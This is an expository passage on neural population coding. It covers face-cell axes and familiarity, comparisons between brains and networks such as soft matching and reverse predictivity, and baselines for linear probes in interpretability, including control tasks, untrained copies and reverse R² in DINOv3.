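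An axis estimated from 36 faces is noisy, so She and colleagues built a baseline from 36 unfamiliar faces. They compared the axis fitted to those faces with the axis fitted to the other 964 unfamiliar faces. They then compared the axis fitted to the 36 familiar faces with the same 964-face axis. In AM and PR, the familiar axis matched the 964-face axis significantly less well than the baseline axis did. In TP, the difference was not significant.

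A general drop in firing to familiar faces would not change a cell's axis in this way. The familiar faces that drove a cell most strongly often had middling projections onto the axis measured with unfamiliar faces, and a change in gain cannot reorder faces. Low-contrast faces, which should weaken responses without reordering them, left the axis unchanged. The familiar and unfamiliar axes also differed when She and colleagues compared 30 familiar and 30 unfamiliar faces with closely matched features.

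The axes for familiar and unfamiliar faces were similar at first, then diverged after 105 milliseconds in AM and about 50 to 70 milliseconds later in PR. A decoder trained on unfamiliar faces therefore recovered the features of familiar faces well from early responses but poorly from late ones. The axes in AM still diverged after the researchers silenced PR with a drug, so the divergence does not seem to depend on feedback from PR.

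Familiarity could be decoded from AM at 95 milliseconds, before the axes diverged. Responses to familiar faces had shifted in activity space in a direction almost orthogonal to the readout directions for facial features, so the shift barely affects the decoded features. It is a change in C, not in S.

The change of axis was consistent across both experiments, but average firing rate was a much less reliable sign of familiarity. Cells fired less to familiar stimuli when these made up about two thirds of the set, but more when familiar faces were only 36 of the 1,036 stimuli. A familiarity decoder based on average firing in the first experiment would therefore have misclassified stimuli in the second.

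Learning does not always change the code this much. Infobae's *Cómo cambia el cerebro cuando aprende a reconocer objetos nuevos* (2026) describes a study that compared monkeys trained to recognize a set of objects with untrained monkeys. Activity in the inferior temporal cortex differed slightly but consistently between the two groups. The effect can be larger when learning changes what a person sees in a picture. La Opinión's *Del caos a la imagen en un instante* reports on patients who viewed photographs reduced to black and white blotches. They recognized 4 percent of the pictures before seeing the originals and 83 percent afterward. Their neurons' responses to the same blotches also became more like their responses to the original photographs. An encoding model that uses only the features of the picture cannot predict such a change.

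### Training a decoder for its conditions of use

A decoder's training data should come from the same stimuli, task and time window as the data it will decode. Pooling several conditions is safer than training on the wrong one, but it can reduce accuracy. The table gives R² for decoding width from units A and B before and after A's axis changes from (3, 1) to (1, 1), assuming width and brightness are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

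| Training data | Tested before the change | Tested after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1.0 | −3.0 |
| After the change | −3.0 | 1.0 |
| Both, in equal amounts | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The pooled decoder gives A no weight and relies on B, whose axis did not change. With more units, it might find a combination that works perfectly in both conditions, but only testing each condition separately would show whether it had.

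If the axis changes during the response, an experimenter can treat each unit's activity in each time window as a separate input to the decoder. Shi and colleagues did this with two windows, which let the decoder use different weights before and after the change. The drawback is that using two windows doubles the number of weights to estimate.

When the condition is unknown during decoding, the activity itself may reveal it. For each picture, Shi and colleagues correlated the population's response at 60 to 80 milliseconds with its response at 100 to 120 milliseconds. A more negative correlation indicated that the cells had switched to the face code. The measure detected the switch for individual human and monkey faces, but the effect was weaker for objects that look like faces.

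Reports on a decoder should give its transfer scores as well as its score on held-out data from the training condition, both for neurons and for units in a language model whose directions vary with context. Correlations are also useful, because different failures can produce the same R². In the table, the transfer R² of −3 comes with a correlation of −1, so the old readout still tracks width perfectly but with the sign reversed. A large enough shift in A's offset would also give an R² of −3, but the correlation would remain 1, and subtracting a constant would fix the decoder.

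## Applying the face-cell analysis to artificial networks

Artificial networks are a good place to test the axis model because researchers can read every unit without noise. Dong and colleagues repeated the face-cell analysis on networks that recognize people. A linear model worked for the networks' units and the axis model did not, so they concluded that these networks and face cells differ in the details of how they represent faces. But the two models are closely related, and the axis model probably failed because of how Dong and colleagues estimated the axes, not because the units lack them.

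### Two models of six networks

The six networks were VGG-Face, DeepID, ResNet-Face, SphereFace, Light-CNN and ArcFace, all well-known face-recognition systems of the 2010s. Dong and colleagues recorded from the layer just before the one that outputs the person's identity. They also recorded from two earlier layers in VGG-Face.

Dong and colleagues took faces from three collections. Multi-PIE supplied 17,430 studio photographs of 249 people, taken from seven angles under ten lighting conditions. LFW and MegaFace contain everyday photographs in which pose, lighting and expression vary freely. Software located 68 landmarks on each face, and PCA then gave 25 shape features and 25 appearance features, as in Chang and Tsao's face space. The researchers rebuilt every photograph from its 50 numbers and showed the networks the rebuilt versions, so the numbers described each input completely.

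The linear model predicts a unit's response as

r = **t**·**f** + b

where **f** lists the 50 features and least squares supplies the weights **t** and the constant b. For the axis model, Dong and colleagues computed the unit's response-weighted average **a**, projected each face onto it to get x = **a**·**f**, and fitted a cubic polynomial:

r = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + c₃x³

Each model's score was the correlation between its predicted responses to held-out faces and the actual responses. On Multi-PIE, the linear model's average correlation was about 0.6 in VGG-Face's second-to-last layer and 0.4 in its last. On the everyday photographs, it was above 0.4 for most networks and close to 0.6 or higher for the four newest. The axis model reached only about 0.25 on all three collections. Faces decoded with the linear model resembled the originals, while those decoded with the axis model looked like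 different people.

Dong and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to recognize people from the linear model's predicted responses. These classifiers did about as well as the networks themselves, and sometimes better. Each predicted response is a weighted sum of the 50 face features, so a linear classifier of the predictions is also a linear classifier of the features. Its accuracy shows that the features distinguish people and that the fitted weights preserve the distinctions, but it would be just as high if the features explained only a small part of the network's activity.

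### One axis per unit in both models

The weights **t** in the linear model are themselves a preferred axis. If the axis model used **t** in place of **a**, it could reproduce the linear model's predictions exactly by setting c₂ and c₃ to zero, so it could never do worse than the linear model on the training faces. The large gap between the two models must therefore come from the difference between **t** and **a**, and does not show that the units have no axis.

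One of Dong and colleagues' checks supports this inference, though they do not draw it themselves. They found that passing the linear model's predictions through a cubic polynomial changed neither encoding nor decoding performance. The axis model is a projection followed by a cubic, so it worked as well as the linear model when its axis was fitted by least squares.

Their explanation is that the linear model has many more fitted parameters. But the response-weighted average also takes 50 weights from the data, without choosing them to minimize the prediction error. Chang and Tsao did minimize the error when they compared the axis and exemplar models, using gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce it. The good result for face cells and the poor one for networks therefore came from different estimators, so the comparison cannot separate a difference in coding from a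 difference in method.

Dong and colleagues describe no whitening step, so the likely fault in the averages is the bias toward leading principal components explained earlier. An invented example shows that this bias could be large enough to explain the gap. Suppose the least-squares prediction for a unit correlates with its response at 0.6, and all 50 features contribute equally to the variance of that prediction. Within shape and within appearance, let the second feature have half the variance of the first, the third a third, and so on. If shape and appearance have the same total variance, using the response-weighted average instead of the least-squares axis lowers the correlation from 0.6 to 0.36. If appearance has far more variance than shape, as can easily happen when appearance is measured by thousands of pixel intensities and shape by 68 landmark positions, the correlation falls to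 0.26.

Raman and Hosoya (2020) avoided the bias in *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing areas*. They also used a 50-dimensional face space and response-weighted averages, but they drew their 2,000 faces from a Gaussian distribution with the same variance in every direction, which makes whitening unnecessary. Units in their network had ramp-shaped tuning along the estimated axis and flat tuning along orthogonal ones. They note that Chang and Tsao had found the same combination in the top layer of a face-recognition network. As with the face cells, the analysis guarantees that tuning in the orthogonal directions has no slope, but not that it has no curvature. So with suitable stimuli, the simple average finds axis-like tuning in artificial units.

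### Unexplained variance without noise

The networks and the face cells more plausibly differ in how much of the response a single axis leaves unexplained. A correlation of 0.6 corresponds to about 36 percent of the variance, whereas the axis model reached 80 percent of the noise ceiling for Chang and Tsao's face cells.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports median noise ceilings of 0.71 and 0.83 for recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, even after excluding the least reliable sites. The networks that Dong and colleagues studied have no trial-to-trial noise, so their ceiling is 100 percent. The 50 features also determine each rebuilt picture, and overfitting can explain little of the missing 64 percent because only 51 numbers were fitted per unit, using thousands of training faces. Nearly all of that 64 percent must therefore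 come from a systematic, nonlinear dependence on the face features. A cubic along the fitted axis did not capture this dependence, so much of it probably involves other directions in face space.

The two studies used such different stimuli that their results don't yet show that networks are less linear than face cells. Chang and Tsao's main set contained only frontal faces with neutral expressions, whereas Dong and colleagues' photographs varied in head angle and lighting, and in two collections also in expression. Turning the head changes many shape features at once. A unit that responds the same way to a person from every angle must be unaffected by those changes, and a single weighted sum may not be able to achieve this while still telling people apart. Showing the networks Chang and Tsao's frontal faces would make the comparison fairer.

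The axis model can also be tested more strictly on a noiseless unit than on any neuron. The model predicts identical responses to two faces with the same projection onto the unit's axis, so one such pair with different responses would refute an exact version of the model. With a neuron, an experimenter would have to show both faces many times to tell a small difference from noise, and could only establish that the model holds approximately.

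### Comparing layers with face patches

Raman and Hosoya mainly asked whether particular layers of a network resemble particular face patches. They trained a network with AlexNet's seven-layer design to distinguish 2,622 people. In each layer, they kept only the units that responded at least twice as strongly to faces as to other objects. They then simulated four earlier macaque experiments on these units and compared the results with the published ones. They did not fit the network to neural data, so a match could not come from a flexible regression.

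One comparison measured whether a unit cares more about shape or appearance. If S is the length of the shape part of a unit's axis and A the length of the appearance part, the index is

(S − A)/(S + A)

which is positive for units that prefer shape and negative for those that prefer appearance. Cells in ML had an average index of 0.29 and those in AM −0.19. The network's average fell from 0.12 in layer 1 to −0.04 in layer 3, −0.15 in layer 5 and −0.27 in layer 7. The higher layers clearly resemble AM more than ML. However, layer 5 is slightly closer to AM than layer 7 is, so this measure does not single out the top layer.

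Tolerance of head angle was higher in layer 7, the top layer, than in layer 1, but still lower than in AM neurons. Raman and Hosoya estimated each unit's axis once with frontal faces and once with profiles, then correlated the two sets of weights across units for each feature. The average correlation was 0.08 in layer 1, 0.22 in layer 7 and 0.31 in AM. The network may have been less tolerant than the neurons because its training pictures contained few profiles.

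For ML, the best match depended on the test:

| Test | Closest layers to ML | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Head angle and identity | 3 and 5 | Patterns of response similarity correlate with ML's at 0.56 and 0.55 |
| Tolerance of image size | 7 | Units prefer faces down to 1/4 of full size, the smallest tested; ML down to about 1/8 |
| Shape or appearance | 1 | Index of 0.12, against 0.29 in ML |
| Number of cartoon features that affect a unit | 1 | Cosine similarity of 0.82 |
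| Light and dark contrasts between parts of the face | None | Cosine similarity below 0.51, no better than chance |

No single layer behaved like ML on all of these tests. Raman and Hosoya suggest that training removes shape information from the middle layers because shape matters little for classifying pictures, while the brain's face system may do more than classify. They acknowledge that their method assumes each monkey experiment sampled ML without much bias. If different experiments recorded from different groups of cells within ML, a combination of layers could still correspond to the patch.

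The resemblance to AM held for networks with five to nine layers and for versions with half or twice as many filters. It also held to some extent for a network trained on ordinary objects and another trained on flowers, though they tolerated changes in head angle less well. Even an untrained network came close on a few tests. Some of the match therefore comes from the architecture or from general visual training. This agrees with the earlier finding that an object-recognition network predicted AM responses about as well as a dedicated face model.

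Raman and Hosoya decoded the face features better from low layers than from high ones, and the low-layer units also had ramps along their estimated axes and flat tuning across them. These units detect local patterns such as edges, and few people would call them face detectors. The low layers probably gave these results because changing a face's shape moves its edges in regular ways, and because early layers have applied fewer nonlinear steps to the picture. Their results are a reason for caution in interpreting the decoding results, and they support the earlier concern that Chang and Tsao's decoding score lacked a baseline.

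### Whether individual units matter

Invertible mixing of units does not affect a linear fit, so the brain and a network could in principle span the same space with completely different units. To test whether their units differ, researchers need a comparison whose result changes when the axes rotate.

In *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), Khosla and Williams pair up the units of two systems so that paired units respond as similarly as possible. If xᵢ and yⱼ are the responses of a unit in each system to the same stimuli, the score is the largest possible value of

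Σ Pᵢⱼ corr(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the share of the matching assigned to that pair, and every unit in a system must receive the same total share. When the systems have equally many units, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing.

Suppose a network has two units, one responding only to width and the other only to brightness, and the two features are uncorrelated and equally variable. A second network with identical units gets a matching score of 1. If the second network's units respond instead to width + brightness and to brightness − width, linear regression still predicts each network's responses perfectly from the other's, but the matching score drops to 0.71.

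The equal-shares rule prevents large layers from matching everything. If each unit were matched to its best partner without this rule, a layer with copies of both width and brightness units would look identical to a system with only width units and to one with only brightness units, although those two systems have nothing in common.

Khosla and Williams used the score to compare pairs of networks trained to classify small photographs. They gradually rotated one network's activity space and recalculated the score at each step. The match was best with the original axes and declined steadily with rotation. If the original axes were arbitrary, rotating them would make no difference on average. The decline occurred in both early and late layers, for two copies of a network that started from different random weights, for two different architectures, and for networks trained on different sets of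 classes.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the comparison to several kinds of neural data and found consistent axes between individuals, between networks, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. They call these axes privileged, meaning that a system uses them rather than other axes that would carry the same information. The networks had no built-in knowledge of faces or places, so shared axes need not reflect the special importance of those categories to people.

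One possible explanation is the nonlinear step that follows each weighted sum. It acts on one unit at a time, so rotating the units before it changes the result. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) use this idea to prove a theorem about networks whose units replace negative inputs with zero. A graph of such a unit's output bends where its input crosses zero, and a linear map cannot remove the bend. If two networks are linearly equivalent both before the nonlinear step and after the next layer's weighted sums, their bends must occur for the same stimuli, so their units must match individually, apart from scale.

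The theorem covers only units whose bends affect the task. If a layer has 100 units and no solution to the task can use fewer than 60 such bends, at least 60 percent of the units must match. A second theorem shows that networks with no redundant units that match linearly at the final layer also match linearly at the earlier layers, with rare exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether brains have redundant units.

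Transformers are a partial exception. Their blocks contain ordinary units with privileged axes, but the theorem does not single out any axes in the residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output. A readout direction in that stream can still be meaningful even if the stream's individual coordinates are not.

Training experiments give some evidence that the axes help a network perform its task. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 networks to classify pictures while pushing one layer either toward or away from the axes of a reference network. The networks pushed toward the reference classified more accurately than those pushed away for every layer tried, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. But the matching score also rises when the overall pattern of activity becomes more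 similar, so the networks may have benefited from resembling a successful network's representation overall, regardless of its axes.

Matching units one by one also has limits. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, predicted the responses of one individual from those of another in three populations: networks trained from different random starts, 31 mice, and human volunteers in a brain scanner. In all three, soft matching was less accurate than linear regression. It was also worse at distinguishing one brain area or layer from another. If two animals of the same species do not match unit by unit, an artificial network should not have to match either animal that way to count as a good model of it.

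In the same experiments, the activities of the simulated population's networks were almost linearly related before each nonlinear step, less so after it, and more so again at the next weighted sums. Inverting the nonlinear step, fitting a linear map and reapplying the step gave better predictions than ordinary regression. An approximate version of this procedure also improved predictions in mice, but not in human brain scans, perhaps because each scanner measurement averages over many neurons.

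*Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* uses weighted sums of a network's units to predict activity in human brain areas that respond strongly to faces, bodies or places. Units that preferred the same category as the brain area were neither necessary nor sufficient for good predictions. Evidently, a network's units can span a space from which the area's activity can be predicted even if none of them behaves like the area. Together, these results suggest that systems share some of their axes, more than chance would produce, but that most of the agreement between networks and brains lies in the spaces the units span.

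### Predicting networks from neurons

Even the representational spaces of networks and brains may match only in part. Researchers usually test whether a network's units predict neurons' responses, but a network can pass that test and still contain many features that the neurons lack. Muzellec and Kar (2025) reversed the regression in *Reverse Predictivity*, using neurons from the macaque inferior temporal cortex to predict individual network units.

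In *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), Muzellec and Kar describe recordings from 288 sites in two monkeys that were sorting 1,320 pictures of objects. They compared the recordings with four networks: AlexNet, Inception-v3, ResNet50v2 and a vision transformer. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that the study also used 300 drawings, outlines and other stylized versions of the same objects.

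Networks that explained about half of the variance in the neurons often contained units that the neurons could not predict. When Muzellec and Kar predicted one monkey's neurons from the other's, they found no such asymmetry. They call the units that neurons predict well "common" and those predicted poorly "unique", and conclude that the unique units represent things the monkey's brain does not.

The main difficulty in comparing a network with the brain this way is that recordings can miss neurons. Suppose that a network has separate units for width, brightness and skin texture, and an experimenter records two neurons in a monkey, one for width and one for brightness. The network's units predict both neurons perfectly, but the neurons predict only two of the three units, so the texture unit looks unique to the network. But the monkey may also have a texture neuron that the electrodes missed,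 in which case the two representations are the same.

The comparison between monkeys only partly answers this worry. Two samples of similar size from the same kind of population should predict each other about equally well, even if each misses many neurons, so the accuracy of the predictions is more informative than their symmetry. If one monkey's neurons predict the other monkey's neurons much better than they predict network units, missing neurons alone are less likely to explain the weaker prediction of the units. Thobani and colleagues also list the effect of recording only some neurons as an open problem for brain-to-model predictions.

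Behavior provides separate evidence that the mismatch is real. Muzellec and Kar compared the 10% of network units that neurons predicted best with the 10% they predicted worst. The best-predicted units were significantly better at predicting which objects people and monkeys found hard to tell apart. We would have less reason to expect this difference if the worst-predicted units merely corresponded to unrecorded neurons, since the animal could use those neurons too. However, a small sample of neurons tends to pick up the strongest signals in the population, which may also matter most for behavior.

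Testing linear regression in both directions can separate models that look equally good in one. Thobani and colleagues compared several networks with human brain scans, including some whose training had encouraged units with similar responses to lie near each other, as they do in the cortex. Regression from the networks to the brain hardly distinguished the models, but regression from the brain to the networks favored those with a moderate amount of this spatial organization. It also separated the models more clearly than soft matching did, so a comparison can be strict without matching single units.

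The asymmetry also depends on how researchers train the network. The newsletter 1B2A (2026) reports a talk in which Muzellec said that larger networks, and networks optimized for a single task, predicted neurons better but were harder to predict from neurons.

Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to reduce the asymmetry directly. They trained networks without labels to recognize altered versions of the same picture, and added a penalty that controlled how quickly variance declined across a layer's principal components. The variance of component i is usually described as proportional to i^−α, so a larger α concentrates the activity in fewer dimensions. They compared the layer's responses to 3,200 pictures with those of 168 sites in the macaque inferior temporal cortex. In the networks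 with the largest α, the neurons explained 29 percent of the variance in the units, up from 12 percent without the penalty.

The network also became clearly worse at predicting the neurons. Kostousov and colleagues combine the two directions into a single score, 2FR/(F + R), where F is how well the network predicts the neurons and R is how well the neurons predict the network. This score rose from about 20 to 31 percent. With R at 29 percent, a combined score of 31 implies that F was only about 33 percent. Activity with fewer dimensions is also easier to predict from a limited number of neurons, whatever those dimensions represent. Some of the gain in R may therefore have come from simplifying the network, without making its features any more like the brain's.

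## Checking that a decoder reveals the network's own organisation

A linear probe can accurately read a property from a network that has learned nothing about it, as Alain and Bengio found with an untrained network. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network organises its activity around the property. Baselines can measure how much of the accuracy comes from training, but we need further tests to find out how prominent the property is in the network's activity.

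### Why a random network allows linear readouts

Suppose an experimenter wants to read the width of a face from a layer of units with random weights. Each unit computes an arbitrary nonlinear function of the picture, and none of them tracks width. But because the units respond differently, a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate width, much as a sum of enough waves can approximate any smooth curve.

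To make this more precise, let ψ(x, ω) be the response to picture x of a unit with random weights ω. If a property z is smooth enough, it equals an average over all possible units, each multiplied by some fixed number β(ω):

z(x) = E[β(ω)ψ(x, ω)]

A layer of d random units is a sample of all possible units, so averaging β(ω)ψ(x, ω) over the layer estimates z(x), just as a poll estimates an election result. The expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where K is the largest response a unit can give and R measures how large the numbers β(ω) need to be. If K is 1 and R is 5, a layer of 2,500 units keeps the expected squared error to at most 0.01. A more complicated property, with an R of 50, could need 250,000 units for the same bound.

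In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, Rahimi and Recht (2007) used random features to speed up kernel machines, which are nonlinear models that make predictions from the similarity between inputs. Fast linear methods applied to the random features did better than the best large-scale kernel machines of the time. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) use the same mathematics to warn that linear readability in a wide enough layer results from having many different units, whatever the network has learned.

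The argument does not establish how wide a network must be for a given property to be decodable, and real layers have only hundreds or thousands of units. Experimenters therefore have to measure how well the property can be decoded from a random network.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The cheapest baseline is to shuffle the labels among the stimuli and train the probe again. Shuffling removes any relation between the activity and the property, so a held-out score that stays above chance points to a fault in the procedure, such as near-copies of the training data in the test set. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a formula for turning such a baseline into a significance test:

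p = (1 + n)/(B + 1)

where B is the number of baseline runs and n is the number that score at least as well as the real one. With 20 runs the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

Shuffling labels only within certain groups can rule out a particular shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes on states from a chain of reasoning. States from early in the chain led to the right answer more often, so the probes could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among states at the same position, which preserved the relation between position and success. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the control probes' by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA and 0.263 in Qwen. Position alone gave scores of only about 0.55.

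Shuffling the labels does not address the random-network problem, because it also makes a property unreadable from a random network. It also does not show how much a probe can memorize. To measure this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced tasks with arbitrary but consistent labels. Hewitt and Liang studied probes that identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, in ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag wherever the word appeared. Since the tags follow no rule, a probe can learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag.

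Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 percent on the real task and 92.8 percent on the control task. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so it could have reached its high real-task accuracy largely by memorizing words. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered real-task accuracy by only 0.1 points. These results are one reason to prefer linear probes, although linear probes also memorize a lot.

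Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The table gives linear probe scores for ELMo's two trained layers and for an untrained layer that receives ELMo's trained word vectors.

| Layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| Trained, first | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Trained, second | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe on the second trained layer is barely more accurate than one on the untrained layer. But words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on information other than memorized words.

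The control score thus depends on the layer as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this objection after finding that a probe based on prompting scored 74 percent on a control task, only 20 points below its score on the real task. It had the worst selectivity of the probes compared, although other experiments in the paper suggested that it was the best probe. Control tasks assume that the network cannot encode random labels, so the probe must learn them. But if the network's activity identifies each word, it already contains most of the information the control task requires.

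*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still recommends control tasks and takes high selectivity to mean that the network genuinely encodes the property. High selectivity does not establish this, because the untrained layer had a selectivity of 20.6 points. Real properties, unlike random labels, usually vary smoothly with the input, so an untrained network can easily be selective.

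### Input-only baselines and untrained copies

An input-only baseline is the same probe trained on the input itself. In the earlier five-pixel strip, if every eye has a darkness of 1, the weights (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) give the eye's position exactly without a network. This can also work for larger pictures. Kutluozen and colleagues decoded the positions of people and animals in synthetic scenes from pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, with an R² of 0.995, higher than for any trained network they tested. Decoding position from a network's activity in these scenes therefore shows only that the network has kept information that was already linearly readable in the input.

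For a language model, the corresponding input is the vector that represents each token before the first layer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* decodes latitude and longitude from place names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The token vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45. After these vectors passed through layers with random weights, R² was about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the last layers. Much of the model's apparent map of the world was therefore already present in the token vectors.

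An untrained copy has the same architecture as the network but new random weights, so running the decoder on it measures how much random features can do. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions because they had not corrected for the number of statistical tests. Similarly, any explanation of how an untrained network solves a task must be false. *Position* (2026) points out that other interpretability methods also give plausible results for untrained networks, including maps of the pixels that most affect an output.

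The salmon paper compares BERT, a language model from 2018, with 100 untrained copies. Linear probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained model, but they did not score significantly higher than on the untrained copies at any layer. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the later layers showed an upward trend and, with 768 units and about 900 training sentences, the probes may have been too noisy to detect a modest advantage. Probes for parts of speech did score higher on BERT's middle layers than on the untrained copies, but by much less than they beat guessing. Probes on the untrained copies can beat guessing because random vectors still distinguish one word from another, and a word's identity usually indicates its part of speech.

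Experimenters can also randomize only part of a network. The place-name experiment kept the trained token vectors, which isolates what the later layers add. Randomizing the whole network instead measures the total effect of training.

### Containing a property and being organized around it

Even a probe that beats every baseline may be reading a property that has little effect on the layer's activity. To separate these cases, Kutluozen and colleagues use an encoding model for the whole layer. In the notation used so far, it is

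**h** = S**f** + **c** + **ε**

where **h** lists the activations, **f** the factors (the stimulus properties being probed), S their coefficients and **c** the offsets. The remainder **ε** is all the activity that is uncorrelated with the factors. If **ε** has little variance compared with S**f**, the factors dominate the layer, and Kutluozen and colleagues call it a linear world model of those factors. At the other extreme, a readout direction exists for every factor, but most of the variance is in **ε**. They call this case a kernel machine.

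For example, suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated units with equal variance. One unit follows width exactly, another follows brightness exactly, and the other 98 respond to other things. A probe recovers width and brightness perfectly by giving those 98 units zero weight, although the two factors account for only 2 percent of the layer's variance.

Reverse R² measures that share. The experimenter predicts the activations from the factors by least squares and computes

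reverse R² = 1 − Σ|**h** − **ĥ**|² / Σ|**h** − **h̄**|²

where **ĥ** is the prediction, **h̄** is the mean activity, and the sums are over stimuli. In the example, forward R², the ordinary probe score, is 1 and reverse R² is 0.02. Muzellec and Kar used a similar reversal when they predicted network units from neurons.

Reverse R² has a ceiling that depends on the network. A linear function of r independent factors can vary in at most r dimensions, and no r dimensions contain more variance than the first r principal components. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the d principal components in descending order, the ceiling is

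C = (λ₁ + … + λᵣ)/(λ₁ + … + λ_d)

Dividing reverse R² by C gives the share of the attainable variance that the factors explain, which makes networks with different spectra easier to compare. But the ratio can mislead when reported alone. In the layer of 100 units, reverse R² and its ceiling C are both 0.02, so the ratio is 1 even though the factors explain only 2% of the layer's variance.

Spectral concentration measures whether the factors lie along the layer's main directions of variation. The experimenter keeps the first r principal components, rescales each to a variance of 1, and computes reverse R² for these components alone. The result is the average share of each component's variance that the factors predict. For example, if r is 2 and two factors predict 90 percent of the first component's variance and 30 percent of the second's, spectral concentration is 0.6.

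The remaining test is whether a probe transfers to a new condition. It should still work there if its direction represents the factor in general, but fail if it depends on accidental features of its training condition. Low scores on these tests count against a linear world model of the chosen factors, but high scores do not prove that a network has one.

### A simulation with known factors

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the tests on small networks. Each stimulus was a random point in a square, and its two coordinates were the factors. The network took 256 fixed random cosine functions of the point as input, passed them through a nonlinear hidden layer, and output the coordinates through a linear readout. The researchers trained some networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and others without it. To measure transfer, they fitted probes to points near the center of the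 square and tested them on points farther out.

| Network with 1,024 units | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Ceiling | Spectral concentration | Transfer R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Close to 1 | 0.996 |
| Untrained | 1.000 | About 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Forward R² did not distinguish the networks, because even the untrained one had already reached about 1 with roughly 100 units. Reverse R² separated all three. Weight decay probably matters because reading a factor from a direction with little variance takes large readout weights, so penalizing those weights favors solutions in which the factors have more variance. Without the penalty, the coordinates could be decoded equally well, but about a fifth of the network's variance was unrelated to them.

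The other measures were less decisive at this width. The untrained network's spectral concentration rose from 0.16 with 4 units to 0.71 with 1,024, and its transfer score approached that of the trained networks. Its reverse R² reached about 80 percent of the ceiling, but only because the ceiling was low, since the network's variance was spread over hundreds of dimensions. For networks like these, raw reverse R² is more informative than its ratio to the ceiling.

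### DINOv3 on synthetic scenes

DINOv3 is a vision transformer that learns from images without labels. To test it, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals in varying positions. Each layout is drawn in two styles, underwater and Wild West, with 10,000 pictures per style. They used probes to read the 12 horizontal and depth positions from a 768-unit summary vector.

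The probe predicted the positions from DINOv3's activity with a forward R² of 0.88, a success by the usual standard. Predicting the activity from the positions gave a reverse R² of only 0.18, compared with 0.02 for an untrained copy of the network. More than four fifths of the variance in DINOv3's activity is therefore not a linear function of the positions.

The first comparison of forward scores exaggerated the effect of training because it used a fixed ridge penalty. The untrained copy's activations varied much less than the trained network's, so the same penalty affected them much more. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised the untrained copy's score from 0.33 to 0.66. The table shows the cross-validated scores, averaged over the two styles, and includes those for raw pixels.

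| Measure | DINOv3 | Untrained copy | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.995 |
| Reverse R² | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Share of ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.42 |

Kutluozen and colleagues conclude from the untrained copy that training adds structure aligned with the factors. But object positions account for about as much of the variance in the pictures' pixels as in DINOv3's summary vector, so training may mainly preserve the prominence that positions already have in the pixels, which random layers would destroy. Averaging the network's outputs for all parts of the picture, instead of using the summary vector, raised reverse R² to 0.28 and the share of the ceiling to 0.47, slightly above the pixels.

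Training also concentrated the position information in fewer directions. Spectral concentration was 0.26 in DINOv3 and 0.03 in the untrained copy. In the underwater scenes, 17 principal components contained 90 percent of the variance that the positions could predict, compared with 55 to 59 components in untrained copies.

For the transfer test, Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on one style and tested them on the other, using the averaged outputs. In DINOv3, the mean correlation between decoded and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. In the untrained copy, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. The gap between the two networks did not shrink across styles, and the researchers regard this as their strongest evidence that DINOv3 has directions for position that do not depend on style.

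However, those directions cannot be used directly as a decoder in the new style. On the summary vector, R² across styles was −58.8, because activations in the two styles differ in scale. After the researchers rescaled the probe's output using half of the new pictures, R² was 0.16 for transfer one way and 0.31 for transfer the other way, compared with at most 0.02 for untrained copies.

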